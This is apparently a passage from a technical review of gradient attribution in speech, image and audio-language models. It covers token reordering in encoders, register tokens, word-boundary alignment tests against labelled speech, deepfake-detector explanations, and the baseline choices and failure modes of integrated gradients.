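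The gradient at the input still finds the right place because backpropagation follows the information back along the route it took. Suppose an encoder reverses three positions, so that $h_1 = x_3$, $h_2 = x_2$ and $h_3 = x_1$, and the score for the first word is $S = 2h_3$. Then

$$\left(\frac{\partial S}{\partial h_1}, \frac{\partial S}{\partial h_2}, \frac{\partial S}{\partial h_3}\right) = (0, 0, 2), \qquad \left(\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_1}, \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}, \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_3}\right) = (2, 0, 0).$$

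Gradients taken at the input place the first word at the beginning, where the speaker said it, but gradients taken at the encoder's output place it at the end.

Schmitt and colleagues tested this on real speech. For each piece of the transcript, they computed the norm of the gradient at every time step, then searched for the best path through these scores that kept the pieces in order. They compared the resulting word boundaries with those from a conventional alignment system. The average errors were:

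| Where they took the gradient | Without reversal | With reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Spectrogram, 10 ms steps | 56 ms | 72 ms |
| After the front end, 60 ms steps | 61 ms | 75 ms |

Both places come before any self-attention. Reversal added about 15 milliseconds to the error, perhaps because the reversed models were worse at recognising speech. If we had read the times from positions in the encoder's output instead, a word spoken one second into a ten-second recording would have appeared at around nine seconds.

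Training can also make an encoder move information between positions. In *Aligner-Encoders*, Stooke, Prabhavalkar and colleagues (2025) trained speech recognisers in which the first output vector has to yield the first piece of the transcript, the second vector the second piece, and so on. The encoder has to pack the whole transcript into the start of the sequence, and it does most of this in a single self-attention layer. On several test sets, these models were about as accurate as conventional ones. The tenth vector in such a model stands for the tenth piece of text, regardless of when the speaker said it.

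Schmitt and colleagues expect reversal to be difficult in encoders with an unbroken residual path. Whisper's encoder is a standard Transformer and has such a path, so the many audio language models built on Whisper are unlikely to reverse a recording completely. Smaller shifts, such as the delay in streaming recognisers, are still possible.

### Image patches that store something else

Image encoders can use some patches' output vectors to represent something other than those patches, though they don't usually rearrange the whole picture. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* that about 2% of the output vectors in DINOv2, a large image encoder, had norms roughly ten times those of the rest. These outliers were mostly in uniform background areas, where a patch looks like its neighbours and adds little information.

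To find out what the outliers contained, the researchers used linear probes, simple models trained to recover a particular piece of information from a vector. They trained some probes to recover the patch's position or its pixels, and others to classify the whole picture from a single vector.

| Probe | Ordinary vectors | Outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the patch, accuracy | 41.7% | 22.8% |
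| Pixels of the patch, error | 18.38 | 25.23 |
| Type of aircraft, accuracy | 17.1% | 79.1% |
| Type of car, accuracy | 10.8% | 85.2% |
| ImageNet category, accuracy | 65.8% | 69.0% |

The outliers held less information about their own patches and usually much more about the whole image, although the difference on ImageNet was small. Darcet and colleagues suggest that the encoder learns to recognise redundant patches and reuses their vectors to store global information. When they trained encoders with a few extra tokens, called registers, that belonged to no patch, the outliers disappeared. With registers, a method for finding objects without labels worked much better on DINOv2, where its score on one benchmark rose from 35.3% to 55.4%, but slightly worse on another encoder, OpenCLIP.

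If a picture shows an aeroplane against a blue sky and a sky token stores information about the aeroplane, the gradient at the encoder's output may be largest at that token. Backpropagating to the pixels would trace the information to the aeroplane, but some gradient may remain in the sky because changing the sky pixels could disturb what the token stores. This is one possible explanation for the high gradients that Zhang and colleagues found in areas of constant colour.

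In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) confirmed that outliers in the largest DINOv2 model tend to occur in redundant areas of the image, but they also found outliers in small encoders. A small version of OpenCLIP had at least as many as a much larger version. In another DINOv2 model, some patches that received unusually strong attention did not have large norms, so filtering out tokens with large norms would miss them.

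*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traces the outliers to a small set of neurons and reports that registers can be added to a model without retraining it. Doing so reduced the outliers, and in vision-language models it improved the match between the text output and the relevant image regions. But *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (2025) reports that if an encoder takes global information from registers instead of combining it from the patches, that information may be harder to trace to a location in the image. Smooth patch features therefore don't by themselves show that a token map is well aligned.

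Most patch vectors seem to still represent roughly their own part of the image. In Darcet and colleagues' tests, the position probe's predictions were off by an average of 0.79 patches for ordinary vectors and 5.09 for outliers. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the encoder adds position information to every patch at the start, and a vector could keep that information while losing the patch's content. The pixel probe is a better test of content, and it was also more accurate on ordinary vectors.

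### Movement inside the language model

Information can keep moving between tokens after the encoder, because each position in a language model can draw on all the earlier ones. In *VocalGrad*, Ryu and Yanaka (2026) looked for this in Kimi-Audio, an audio language model. In each of their speech clips, one property, such as volume or pitch, rises or falls over time. They divided the audio tokens into four equal segments and trained linear probes to tell rising clips from falling ones using only the last token of each segment. Guessing would be right half the time.

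| Where the probe reads | Layer 1 | Layer 10 | Layer 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of segment 1 | 85.5% | 82.8% | 75.1% |
| End of segment 2 | 78.3% | 69.6% | 65.7% |
| End of segment 3 | 78.5% | 69.5% | 64.7% |
| End of segment 4 | 92.4% | 89.8% | 80.5% |
| Position that predicts the answer | 93.1% | 88.8% | 85.5% |

Accuracy is highest in the last segment, lower in the first and lowest in the middle. The dip would make sense if tokens mainly held information about nearby sound, because clips with rising and falling volume differ most at the two ends and are similarly loud in the middle. If each token carried a running summary of the clip, accuracy should rise from the first segment to the last. The last segment's lead over the first suggests that some information accumulates as well. Ryu and Yanaka leave open how much of the pattern comes from the sound, the position of the token or the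 model's processing.

When the question came after the audio, more of the information moved to the text. By layer 25, the probe was 78.7% accurate at the last token of the question, compared with 74.1% at the best audio token. A large gradient at a text position deep in the model may therefore reflect something in the sound. But a probe only shows that information is present. Kimi-Audio answered just 51.8% of the questions correctly in the main test, so it evidently made little use of the information the probes detected.

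### Models without a separate encoder

Some recent models have no encoder to move information before the language model receives it. Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026) studied two of them, Google's Gemma-4 12B and Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling-Small, in *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders*. Gemma-4 12B cuts the waveform into separate windows of 640 samples, or 40 milliseconds, and turns each into a token with a single linear projection. It does the same with image patches of 48 by 48 pixels. Inkling-Small uses image patches of 40 by 40 pixels and passes them through a small network. Its audio tokens come from spectral features.

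Aligning input tokens with the signal is simple in Gemma-4 12B, because each audio token depends only on its own 40 milliseconds. But the early layers of both models do much of the processing that an encoder would do. When the researchers replaced the text or image accompanying a recording, the recording's vectors in Gemma-4 12B stayed well above 0.9 in similarity to the originals up to layer 12, then began to diverge.

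Harwath and colleagues then processed text, image and audio separately up to a chosen layer before combining them, and asked questions that required both the image and the sound. Combining the inputs by layer 12 left both models' accuracy about the same as usual. Combining them much later lowered Gemma-4 12B's accuracy from about 40% to the 25% expected from guessing, and Inkling-Small's from about 44% to 37%.

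The researchers also compared the audio tokens' vectors at each layer with labels for the sounds and words spoken at that moment. The match with speech sounds peaked at layer 8 in Gemma-4 12B and layer 7 in Inkling-Small, and the match with words peaked at layer 9 in both. Up to that point, the tokens carried information about their own stretch of speech. Both matches then fell quickly, while similarity to the meaning of the whole sentence started to rise at layer 10. We can't tell from this whether the word information moved to other positions or only changed form, but the link between a token and its moment in the recording becomes harder to detect.

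In Inkling-Small, the audio and image vectors stayed much the same in every context, yet combining the inputs late still hurt the model's answers. The vectors that did change belonged to the boundary tokens, which mark where one kind of input ends and the next begins. Harwath and colleagues conclude that the model stores most of its information about the relation between the inputs in these tokens. Because boundary tokens stand for no part of the signal, a map based on token vectors in the later layers cannot show this information.

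### Where to take the gradient

One can find which part of a signal an answer is sensitive to by taking the gradient before the first self-attention layer and grouping it by the front end's receptive fields. The exact point before that layer matters less. In Schmitt and colleagues' tests, the errors were only 3 to 5 milliseconds smaller at the spectrogram than at the front end's output.

Comparing gradients at the input with gradients at later layers is a good way to check whether positions in the encoder's output still correspond to times in the recording. If the gradient for a word is high at one second in the input but at nine seconds in the encoder's output, the encoder has moved the information and the positions no longer match. In Gemma-4 12B and Inkling-Small, the gradient should come from before the language model's first layer, because the model's early layers already act as an encoder.

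## Speech recognition as a test with known timings

Attribution research usually lacks a known answer to test against, but speech recognition provides one. People have listened to recordings and marked when each word starts and ends. If a model transcribes a word correctly, it presumably got much of its information from the part of the recording where the word is spoken. Zeyer and colleagues tested gradients in sixteen speech recognisers, three of them language models with speech input, by turning the gradients into word boundaries and comparing these with the marked ones.

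### From gradients to word boundaries

The method starts from the correct transcript, fed to the model by teacher forcing. For each transcript token $a_s$ and each time frame $t$, it calculates the norm of the gradient,

$$n_{s,t} = \left\| \nabla_{x_t} \log p(a_s \mid a_1, \dots, a_{s-1}, x) \right\|_2 ,$$

where $x_t$ is the frame's slice of the input, for example one spectrogram column. The square of $n_{s,t}$ is the frame's gradient energy. The method then takes the logarithm of each norm, adds a correction for loudness and applies a softmax over time, which amounts to

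$$G_{s,t} = \log \frac{n_{s,t}\, L_t^{\rho}}{\sum_{t'} n_{s,t'}\, L_{t'}^{\rho}} .$$

Here $L_t$ is the loudness around frame $t$, measured as the root-mean-square amplitude over 25 milliseconds and divided by its highest value in the recording. The researchers set $\rho$ to 0.5, so a frame with a quarter of the maximum amplitude gets half the weight.

Without the loudness factor, $G_{s,t}$ would be the logarithm of the frame's share of the token's total gradient norm. Using gradient energy instead of the norm would double every log-norm, which would sharpen the softmax and could move some boundaries.

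The scores form a grid with a row for each token and a column for each frame. Dynamic programming finds the path with the highest total score, assigning every frame to a token or to silence. Tokens must stay in order and last at least one frame each, and silence can't occur within a word. The resulting path gives the word boundaries.

The sixteen models come from four families. Whisper and three others are encoder-decoders, and three are language models. Both kinds generate the transcript one token at a time. The remaining nine are CTC models and transducers, which link their output directly to encoder frames. For these nine, the researchers computed each token's probability by summing over all the ways of aligning the transcript with the audio.

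### How large the errors are

The recordings come from TIMIT, a collection of read sentences, and Buckeye, a collection of spontaneous speech. The researchers used five hours of Buckeye, with every speaker represented in proportion, and cut it at silences of a second or more. Their main measure is the average distance between a predicted word boundary and the marked one.

They also compared the gradients with each model's own timing information. This is the probability of each token at each frame for CTC models and transducers, and the attention from text to audio for encoder-decoders and language models. Only some attention heads follow the timing of speech, so the researchers used labelled TIMIT recordings to select the best eight, a step the gradients didn't need.

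The results on Buckeye include the following. The last two columns give the proportion of boundaries within 50 milliseconds of the marked position.

| Model | Error, gradient | Error, own aligner | Within 50 ms, gradient | Within 50 ms, own aligner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voxtral | 74 ms | 52 ms | 51.0% | 65.5% |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 104 ms | 79 ms | 43.1% | 39.8% |
| Canary-Qwen | 99 ms | 211 ms | 40.6% | 16.3% |
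| Whisper-large-v3 | 53 ms | 49 ms | 66.2% | 69.1% |
| OWLS-1B | 180 ms | 51 ms | 32.9% | 69.1% |
| FastConformer-CTC (streaming) | 158 ms | 366 ms | 30.1% | 2.2% |

The Montreal Forced Aligner, a conventional system made for this task, had an error of 32 milliseconds and placed 90% of boundaries within 50 milliseconds of the correct time. *Tradition or Innovation* (2024), an independent comparison, also found it more accurate than newer aligners, with a mean error for words in TIMIT of 21.9 milliseconds, compared with 34.3 for WhisperX and 68.5 for MMS.

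On Buckeye, the gradient had a smaller error than the model's own aligner in only four of the sixteen models: Canary-Qwen and three streaming recognisers. Still, Voxtral's error of 74 milliseconds is slightly less than the 80 milliseconds that one of its signal tokens corresponds to. In Phi-4-multimodal, the gradient placed more boundaries within 50 milliseconds than attention did, so its higher average error probably comes from a minority of large errors. In OWLS-1B, an encoder-decoder whose attention follows the timing well, the gradient did much worse than attention.

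The accuracy of attention as a baseline depends on which heads are used and how the text is split. *Whisper Has an Internal Word Aligner* (2025) scores word boundaries with a 50-millisecond tolerance. On one test set, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 41.2 with Whisper's fixed set of heads and text split into ordinary word pieces. It rose to 80.7 with automatically selected heads and text split into single characters. The single best head, which can only be identified using the true boundaries, reached 90.4.

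Attribution usually explains what a model wrote, which may differ from the correct transcript, so Zeyer and colleagues also tested alignment on the models' own transcripts of Buckeye. For words that matched the reference, the gradient's error was 87 milliseconds in Voxtral and 66 in Whisper-large-v3, compared with 67 and 66 for attention. The gradients were therefore still usable on the models' own output.

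Some of the error is a consistent shift. In MMS-FA, a CTC model made for alignment, the gradient placed word starts 93 milliseconds too early on average and word ends 91 milliseconds too early. Word lengths were therefore almost exactly right, but the words were early by more than four of the model's 20-millisecond steps. Words timed from the model's own probabilities were 60 milliseconds too short. In Whisper-base, the gradient's average shift was only 4 milliseconds at either end of a word. Anyone reading precise times from a gradient map should first measure the shift for that model.

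### Gradients in silence

Gradients stay active in silent frames, so the decoder can easily stretch a word into the pause beside it. To prevent this, it needs a good score for silence to compete with the token scores. The researchers tried three. The first was a constant. The second was the mean of the token scores at that frame plus a multiple of their standard deviation. The third used loudness,

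$$\beta_t = \mu_t - \lambda\, z(L_t)\, \sigma_t ,$$

where $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the mean and standard deviation of the token scores at frame $t$, and $z(L_t)$ is the number of standard deviations by which the frame is louder than average. In a quiet frame $z$ is negative, so silence scores above the average token. In a loud frame it scores below.

The effect of these corrections on Buckeye was large:

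| Silence score | Loudness weight on tokens | Voxtral | Whisper-large-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant ($-5$) | None | 174 ms | 99 ms |
| Mean plus one standard deviation | None | 94 ms | 70 ms |
| Mean plus one standard deviation | $\rho = 0.5$ | 75 ms | 53 ms |
| Based on loudness ($\lambda = 2$) | $\rho = 0.5$ | 74 ms | 53 ms |

Most of Voxtral's improvement came from a better silence score that uses no information about loudness. The loudness weight removed about another 20 milliseconds of error. The choice of constant somewhat exaggerates the gain from the silence score, since a constant of $-8$ worked better than $-5$ when the researchers tried both with the loudness weight. Voxtral's attention needed much less correction. With the constant of $-5$, its error was 59 milliseconds without the loudness weight and 53 with it.

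The correction makes the timings more accurate but weaker as evidence about the gradient, because loudness is a property of the recording and would be the same for any model. Running the decoder with a flat gradient, so that it uses only loudness and word order, would show how accurate the timings are without information from the gradient. If a map is meant to explain a model, showing the uncorrected gradient beside the loudness is safer than multiplying the two.

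### Norms, characters and repeated passes

The choice of norm hardly matters. Voxtral's error was 73 milliseconds with the L0.5 norm and 74 with L1 or L2. Adding up the signed slopes instead of taking a norm raised Voxtral's error to 112 milliseconds and MMS-FA's from 121 to 197. Multiplying the gradient by the input before taking the L2 norm changed the errors by one to three milliseconds, in either direction.

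The researchers also tried SmoothGrad and VarGrad, which combine gradients from noisy copies of the input, as well as integrated gradients and a related method, expected gradients. None beat a single backward pass, although the paper gives no figures for this comparison.

The size of the output tokens had a much larger effect. In the main comparison, the researchers split the transcript for encoder-decoders and language models into single characters, with a separate token at each word boundary. With the usual subword tokens, the gradient's error rose from 74 to 118 milliseconds in Voxtral and from 53 to 108 in Whisper-large-v3. Models normally answer in subwords, so the timing for an ordinary answer is likely to be less precise than in the main comparison.

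Gradient attribution works badly with characters in models that do not generate tokens sequentially. In Parakeet CTC, using characters raised the gradient's timing error from 117 to 4,167 milliseconds. The researchers attribute this to the lack of a separate acoustic signal for each character in such models.

### How far into the encoder to go

Zeyer and colleagues also took gradients at several depths of two encoders. Whisper-large-v3 processes a whole recording at once, while the streaming FastConformer-CTC must produce text as the audio arrives. A positive offset means the boundaries are late.

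| Where they took the gradient | Whisper, error | Whisper, mean offset | FastConformer, error | FastConformer, mean offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrogram | 53 ms | −10 ms | 158 ms | −80 ms |
| Start of the encoder | 44 ms | −9 ms | 152 ms | −63 ms |
| One quarter through | 42 ms | −9 ms | 145 ms | −33 ms |
| Halfway | 41 ms | −9 ms | 146 ms | +73 ms |
| Three quarters through | 39 ms | −9 ms | 229 ms | +196 ms |
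| Encoder output | 42 ms | −13 ms | 305 ms | +274 ms |

Whisper's gradient, taken at three quarters of the encoder's depth, had a smaller timing error than its attention, which was off by 49 milliseconds. The depth was chosen on Buckeye, but the advantage also held on TIMIT, where the gradient's error was 33 milliseconds and attention's was 42. Taking the gradient at this depth instead of at the spectrogram reduced the error by 14 milliseconds, but 9 of those were gained before the first self-attention layer. Going deeper reduces the error only a little more, and it relies on the encoder keeping information at its original position in time.

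In the FastConformer encoder, the average boundary moves by 354 milliseconds between the spectrogram and the encoder output, more than four of the encoder's 80-millisecond steps. The delay builds up through the layers, so a map made at the output would show the model responding to a word after the speaker had finished it. This is a milder version of the time reversal that Schmitt and colleagues found.

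The depth of the output that supplies the target score also matters. OWSM-CTC has extra outputs partway through its encoder, trained to produce the same transcript. On Buckeye, the gradient's error was 145 milliseconds for the output after block 6 and 198 milliseconds for the final output after block 27. The error in the model's own timings rose much less, from 110 to 121 milliseconds. Gradients may become less precise as they pass back through more layers, but the outputs at different depths may also rely on different parts of the sound.

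### The cost of a backward pass per token

For each second of audio, Whisper-large-v3 took 24 milliseconds for the forward pass and 277 for the backward passes, about 12 times as long. The ratio is higher for CTC models because the gradient also has to pass through the sum over alignments. MMS-FA took 6 milliseconds for the forward pass and 272 for everything the gradient required, about 45 times as long.

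For this reason, Zeyer and colleagues do not recommend gradients as a practical aligner. The drawback matters less when someone wants to examine only a few answers.

### What a timing error leaves out

The decoder uses the order of the words, which a raw map doesn't include. Suppose a recording has four frames and two words, with no silence, and the first word is spoken in frame 1. The words' shares of gradient norm are as follows.

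| | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Frame 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First word | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Second word | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The map for the first word is wrongly brightest in frame 4. But the decoder has to put the first word before the second, so it has only three choices. Ending the first word after frame 1 gives a product of $0.3 \times 0.3 \times 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.0081$. Ending it after frame 2 or 3 gives 0.0027 or 0.0009. The decoder picks the first option, the largest product, which puts the boundary in the right place even though half of the first word's score is in frame 4.

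A low boundary error can therefore occur even when the map has stray bright patches, which would mislead someone looking at the map for a single word. The error also depends on whether frames can be assigned to silence. When the researchers removed this option for Whisper-base, the gradient's error rose from 76 to 138 milliseconds. A direct test of raw maps would measure how much of each word's gradient energy falls between its marked boundaries, without using a decoder.

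Transcription is also an unusually favourable task for testing attribution, because most of the evidence for a word is in the sound of that word. Evidence that a speaker is sarcastic, or that one sound came before another, may be spread over several seconds. Even in transcription, a model recognises some words largely from context. For this reason, Wu, Bell and Rajan (2023) tested explanations on phoneme recognition instead in *Can We Trust Explainable AI Methods on ASR?*. A phoneme is a single speech sound, and usually only nearby sounds affect how a model recognises it.

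They used LIME, which masks random segments and fits a linear model to the effects, on one sentence read by 630 TIMIT speakers. The top-ranked segment was correct for 40% of phonemes, compared with at most 3% for a random ranking. Masking only within a short sliding window raised this to 49%, and using equal 70-millisecond segments instead of the hand-marked ones raised it to 86%. Part of the last gain comes from easier scoring, since nearly 40% of the marked phonemes overlapped several of the equal segments and any of these counted as correct.

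A model can also find the right sound and still give the wrong answer. *TRACE* builds ten-second scenes from separate sounds, so the time of each event is known, and asks audio language models which sounds occur, how often and in what order. In most of the models' errors, the attribution, calculated by masking, still favoured the relevant event. The threshold was low, since the event only needed more attribution per unit of time than the clip as a whole. But the result is consistent with a model that detects both sounds in a question about order, which would be enough for a perfect score on a timing test, and then gets the order wrong.

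### Cues within the spectrogram

Attribution maps for speech can be checked against known answers in frequency as well as time, because phoneticians have established which frequencies distinguish many sounds. *SPES* (Fucci, Gaido and colleagues, 2024) produces spectrogram maps for speech recognition and translation that can be checked this way. It groups neighbouring spectrogram cells of similar power into patches and masks about half of the patches at random, 20,000 times. Each cell's score is the average change in the model's output probabilities when that cell is masked. These maps measure the effect of masking, so they do not validate gradient attribution, but they show what a detailed map of speech can contain.

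The scores were higher inside a word's time span than outside it, and the difference was statistically significant. For the word "so", they were high above 4,000 hertz, where the hiss of an "s" is strongest. For "no", they peaked near 300 hertz, where an "n" has its low murmur. Maps for punctuation marks and the word "years" were scattered. The researchers suggest that the model predicts these tokens from the preceding text, such as a number before "years". A decoder that must give every token at least one frame would still assign them a time.

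In the follow-up *Echoes of Phonetics*, Fucci, Gaido and colleagues (2025) applied the method to 2,191 TIMIT recordings that their recogniser had transcribed without errors. They kept the top 3% of cells in each map and compared them with measured acoustic properties. Vowels have formants, which are frequency bands strengthened by the shape of the mouth and throat. The first two largely determine which vowel we hear. The top cells included the first formant in 71.4% of cases for men and 64.8% for women, and the second in 73.7% and 72.4%. They included the fourth in only about 29% of cases for either group.

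Results for consonants were similar. The top cells covered the release of a "t" or "p" better than the near-silence before it. They included the spectral peak of "sh" about three quarters of the time. The sound "f" has a flatter spectrum, and the top cells included its peak in only 20.3% of cases for men and 8.4% for women.

These matches make the maps plausible to a phonetician, but they are weaker evidence that the maps are faithful, because the first two formants and the peak of a "sh" also tend to be among the strongest parts of the spectrogram. A map that only followed loudness would produce many of the same matches, so the maps need to be compared with loudness here too.

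### Known answers in fake speech

Attribution is harder to test on deepfake detectors, which classify speech as genuine or synthetic, because listeners often cannot tell where the evidence is. Researchers can address this by using recordings in which only known stretches are fake. Grinberg, Kumar and colleagues (2025) did so in *What Does an Audio Deepfake Detector Focus on?*, which compared four attribution methods on a detector built on wav2vec 2.0.

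The methods gave conflicting results. On ordinary test recordings, DeepSHAP attributed the detector's decisions more to the parts without speech, while Grad-CAM attributed them more to speech. On the partly fake recordings, GradientSHAP, which averages gradients between a baseline and the input, gave the fake stretches below-average importance, while the other three methods gave them above-average importance. The gap was small, with GradientSHAP placing 40% of its attribution in the fake stretches and the others 42% to 45%. GradientSHAP still did best on one of the masking tests, so which method looks best can depend on the test.

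A second study locates the evidence in frequency as well as time. In *A Data-Driven Diffusion-based Approach for Audio Deepfake Explanations*, Grinberg, Kumar and colleagues (2025) used genuine recordings and copies resynthesised by a vocoder, a program that generates a waveform from a spectrogram. Both versions have the same words, speaker and timing, so subtracting one spectrogram from the other shows what the vocoder changed. They smoothed the spectrograms and marked the 5% of cells with the largest relative difference as the correct answer. *GRIDEX* (2026) uses the same approach and warns that it is less reliable for full text-to-speech or voice conversion, where timing and intonation may also differ.

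They compared established attribution methods with diffusion models trained to predict the marked cells. The F1 scores on two datasets were:

| Method | VocV4 | LibriSeVoc |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSHAP | 6.5 | 4.2 |
| GradientSHAP | 7.3 | 5.8 |
| AttnLRP | 8.3 | 4.2 |
| Diffusion model using the detector's features | 45.7 | 49.7 |
| Diffusion model using only the spectrogram | 55.3 | 49.3 |

If a map also marks 5% of the cells, random marking would score 5, so the established methods did little better than chance. They also gave similar maps for two vocoded copies of the same recording, even though the vocoders had left artefacts in different places. The researchers suspect that the maps highlight the content of the speech.

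The marked cells show where the two recordings differ most, though, and the detector may use only a few of them or rely on fainter differences elsewhere. A faithful map would then score badly. The diffusion models' high scores do not show that the detector uses the marked cells, because those models learned from them directly, and the best model on VocV4 never used the detector.

Grinberg and colleagues therefore kept the highlighted parts of each fake and replaced the rest with the genuine recording. If a map had found what the detector used, the detector should have stayed confident that the recording was fake. On VocV4, its confidence fell by 91% to 96% with the established methods and by 68% with the diffusion model that used the detector's features. On LibriSeVoc, GradientSHAP did slightly better than that diffusion model, with a drop of 81% against 85%, although it matched far fewer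 of the marked cells.

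## Integrated gradients and other corrections to the plain gradient

Two small functions show how far sensitivity and dependence can come apart.

The first is $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, which rises until $x = 1$ and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0 because a small change to $x$ has no effect, yet setting $x$ to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0. This is called *saturation*, and it would occur in speech recognition if a word were loud enough that making it slightly quieter didn't change the transcript but silencing it did.

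The second is $\max(a, b)$ with $a = 1.0$ and $b = 0.9$. All the gradient falls on $a$, but removing $a$ lowers the output by only 0.1, because $b$ then sets the maximum. Removing $b$ alone leaves the output unchanged, and removing both lowers it by 1.0. This is *redundancy*, which may occur when a speaker says the name of a city twice.

Gradients can shrink when a model is confident, as Nguyen and colleagues point out. This kind of saturation does little harm because it scales the gradient for every input by the same factor, so the shares of gradient energy do not change. If the model chooses between two tokens and gives one a probability $p$, the slope of $\log p$ with respect to the difference in logits is $1 - p$, so at 99% confidence every gradient is a hundredth of what it would be for the logit difference itself. Saturation inside the network is worse because it can affect some inputs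 and not others.

### Gradient times input

The cheapest correction multiplies each slope by the input value:

$$A_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}.$$

This estimates how much the score would fall if $x_i$ went to zero, assuming the slope at the input stays constant. The estimate is exact for a linear model such as $3a + b$.

Multiplying the gradient by the input fixes neither of the new failures. For the saturated function it gives $2 \times 0 = 0$, and for the maximum it gives 1.0 to $a$ and 0 to $b$. It also counts interactions twice. With $S = ab$, $a = 2$ and $b = 3$, each input gets an attribution of 6, although $S$ itself is only 6. An input whose value is zero always gets an attribution of zero, even if the model is responding to the absence of something.

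### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients use the average slope on a straight path from a baseline $x'$ to the input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\, d\alpha .$$

The scores add up to the difference between the target score on the input and on the baseline, a property called completeness. To derive it, write $x(\alpha) = x' + \alpha(x - x')$ for the point reached at $\alpha$. By the chain rule,

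$$\frac{d}{d\alpha} S(x(\alpha)) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\, \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}(x(\alpha)).$$

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives $S(x) - S(x') = \sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i$. This also holds for functions with kinks, as long as the path crosses the kinks only at isolated points.

For the saturated function with a baseline of 0, the path is $2\alpha$. The slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the average slope is 0.5 and the score is $2 \times 0.5 = 1$, which matches the effect of removing $x$. For $S = ab$ with a baseline of 0, each input gets 3, so there is no double counting either.

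Integrated gradients does not solve the problem of redundant inputs. For the maximum, the path is $(\alpha, 0.9\alpha)$. Because $a$ is larger all along this path, $a$ gets 1.0 and $b$ gets 0. Shapley values would give 0.55 and 0.45, because they average over adding $a$ first and adding $b$ first. Both attributions satisfy completeness, which fixes their total but not how it is divided between $a$ and $b$.

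In *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) give an example in which integrated gradients are zero for both variables. The function is $\max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 2)$, with input $(0, 0)$ and baseline $(-1, -1)$. The output is 0 along the whole path between them, although raising $x_1$ to 2.1 would produce an output of 0.1. Zero is the correct score for contribution, because the input and the baseline give the same output and there is no difference to divide between the variables, but the paper presents it as a failure. Measuring how other changes to the input could affect the output requires a different method.

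### What counts as missing

With integrated gradients, any value that equals its baseline value gets a score of zero, so each choice of baseline leaves something out.

| Baseline | What the scores describe | What gets little or no attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | The presence of sound | Pauses |
| Noise | The difference from one sample of noise | Sounds that resemble the noise |
| Black image | Brightness and colour | Black areas, including black text |
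| Blurred copy of the image | Fine detail | Smooth areas, overall colour and layout |
| Padding tokens in place of text | The wording | Any tokens the baseline keeps |

Suppose a score depends on how quiet a gap in the speech is, with $S = 1 - x$, where $x$ is the sound level in the gap. The gradient is $-1$. If the gap is silent ($x = 0$), its attribution with a silent baseline is 0, because $x$ does not change along the path. With a noisy baseline of $x' = 1$, its attribution is $(0 - 1) \times (-1) = 1$. The same pause can therefore seem irrelevant or fully responsible for the score, depending on the baseline.

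An array of zeros does not always represent silence or a black image. Zero is silence in a waveform, but in a log spectrogram it stands for a power of one unit, because $\log 1 = 0$, and silence is the lowest value in the grid. If preprocessing subtracts the average colour from an image, zeros stand for that colour.

The format also changes the path. In a waveform, going from silence to the recording is like playing the recording at increasing volume. In a log spectrogram, each cell rises from the floor in proportion to its final level, so the intermediate sounds have unusually little contrast between loud and quiet. Both paths connect the same two sounds, so their attributions add up to the same total, but they may divide that total differently.

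For text, the path runs between embeddings, and points along it usually do not correspond to any word. Bau Lab's notes describe a 2024 variant, UDIG, with a curved path that stays closer to real word embeddings. They also list zero embeddings, average embeddings and random text as possible baselines. According to the notes, the choice of baseline can change the scores dramatically. Silence is at least a common input for a model like Voxtral, which pads its recordings, though a completely silent recording may still be unusual. The safest practice is to try two or three baselines and trust only the parts of the map that stay the same.

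### Eight steps from a black image

Jiang, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Real Images, Worse Judgments*, used integrated gradients in a study of whether pictures distort a model's judgement of words. They asked five vision-language models to rate how concrete 2,082 English words are and how easily 2,108 words call up a mental image, ratings that should depend only on the word. Each word came with no image, a white image, random noise, a mismatched photograph or a photograph retrieved for that word.

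Retrieved photographs often raised the models' ratings. For Qwen2.5-VL, the root-mean-square error on abstract words rose from 0.77 without an image to 1.07 with a photograph from ImageNet, on a five-point scale. On concrete words, where a higher rating is usually right, the error fell from 1.14 to 0.82. In a matched test of 500 words with 50 people, photographs also raised human ratings of imagery, but generally by less than the models'. When annotators judged the photograph unrelated to the word, people's ratings rose by 0.05 on average and the models' by 0.30 to 1.65, on a seven-point scale.

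These comparisons measure dependence directly by changing the image. Jiang and colleagues then used integrated gradients on Qwen2.5-VL for a single word, "nature", which people rate at 2.92. The baseline replaced the image with a black one and the user's text with padding tokens, but kept the chat template. The target score was the logit of the predicted token. They applied the method at the first block of the language model, used eight integration steps, and compared the total absolute scores of image and text tokens.

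| Image shown | Predicted rating | Image tokens' share of attribution |
|---|---|---|
| White | 3 | 0.2% |
| Noise | 3 | 4.5% |
| ImageNet photograph | 5 | 7.8% |
| Wikimedia photograph | 5 | 9.9% |

The image's share rose along with the error, which is consistent with the photographs misleading the model. But the rows are for different outputs, since the target is the logit of "3" in the first two and of "5" in the others. The white image's share also depends on the baseline, and would be exactly zero if the baseline were white. The baseline also accounts for part of the text's large share, because replacing the user's text with padding removes both the word and the request for a rating. Taking absolute values breaks completeness. Two text tokens with scores of 3 and −3 together add nothing to the score difference, but they add 6 to the text's total.

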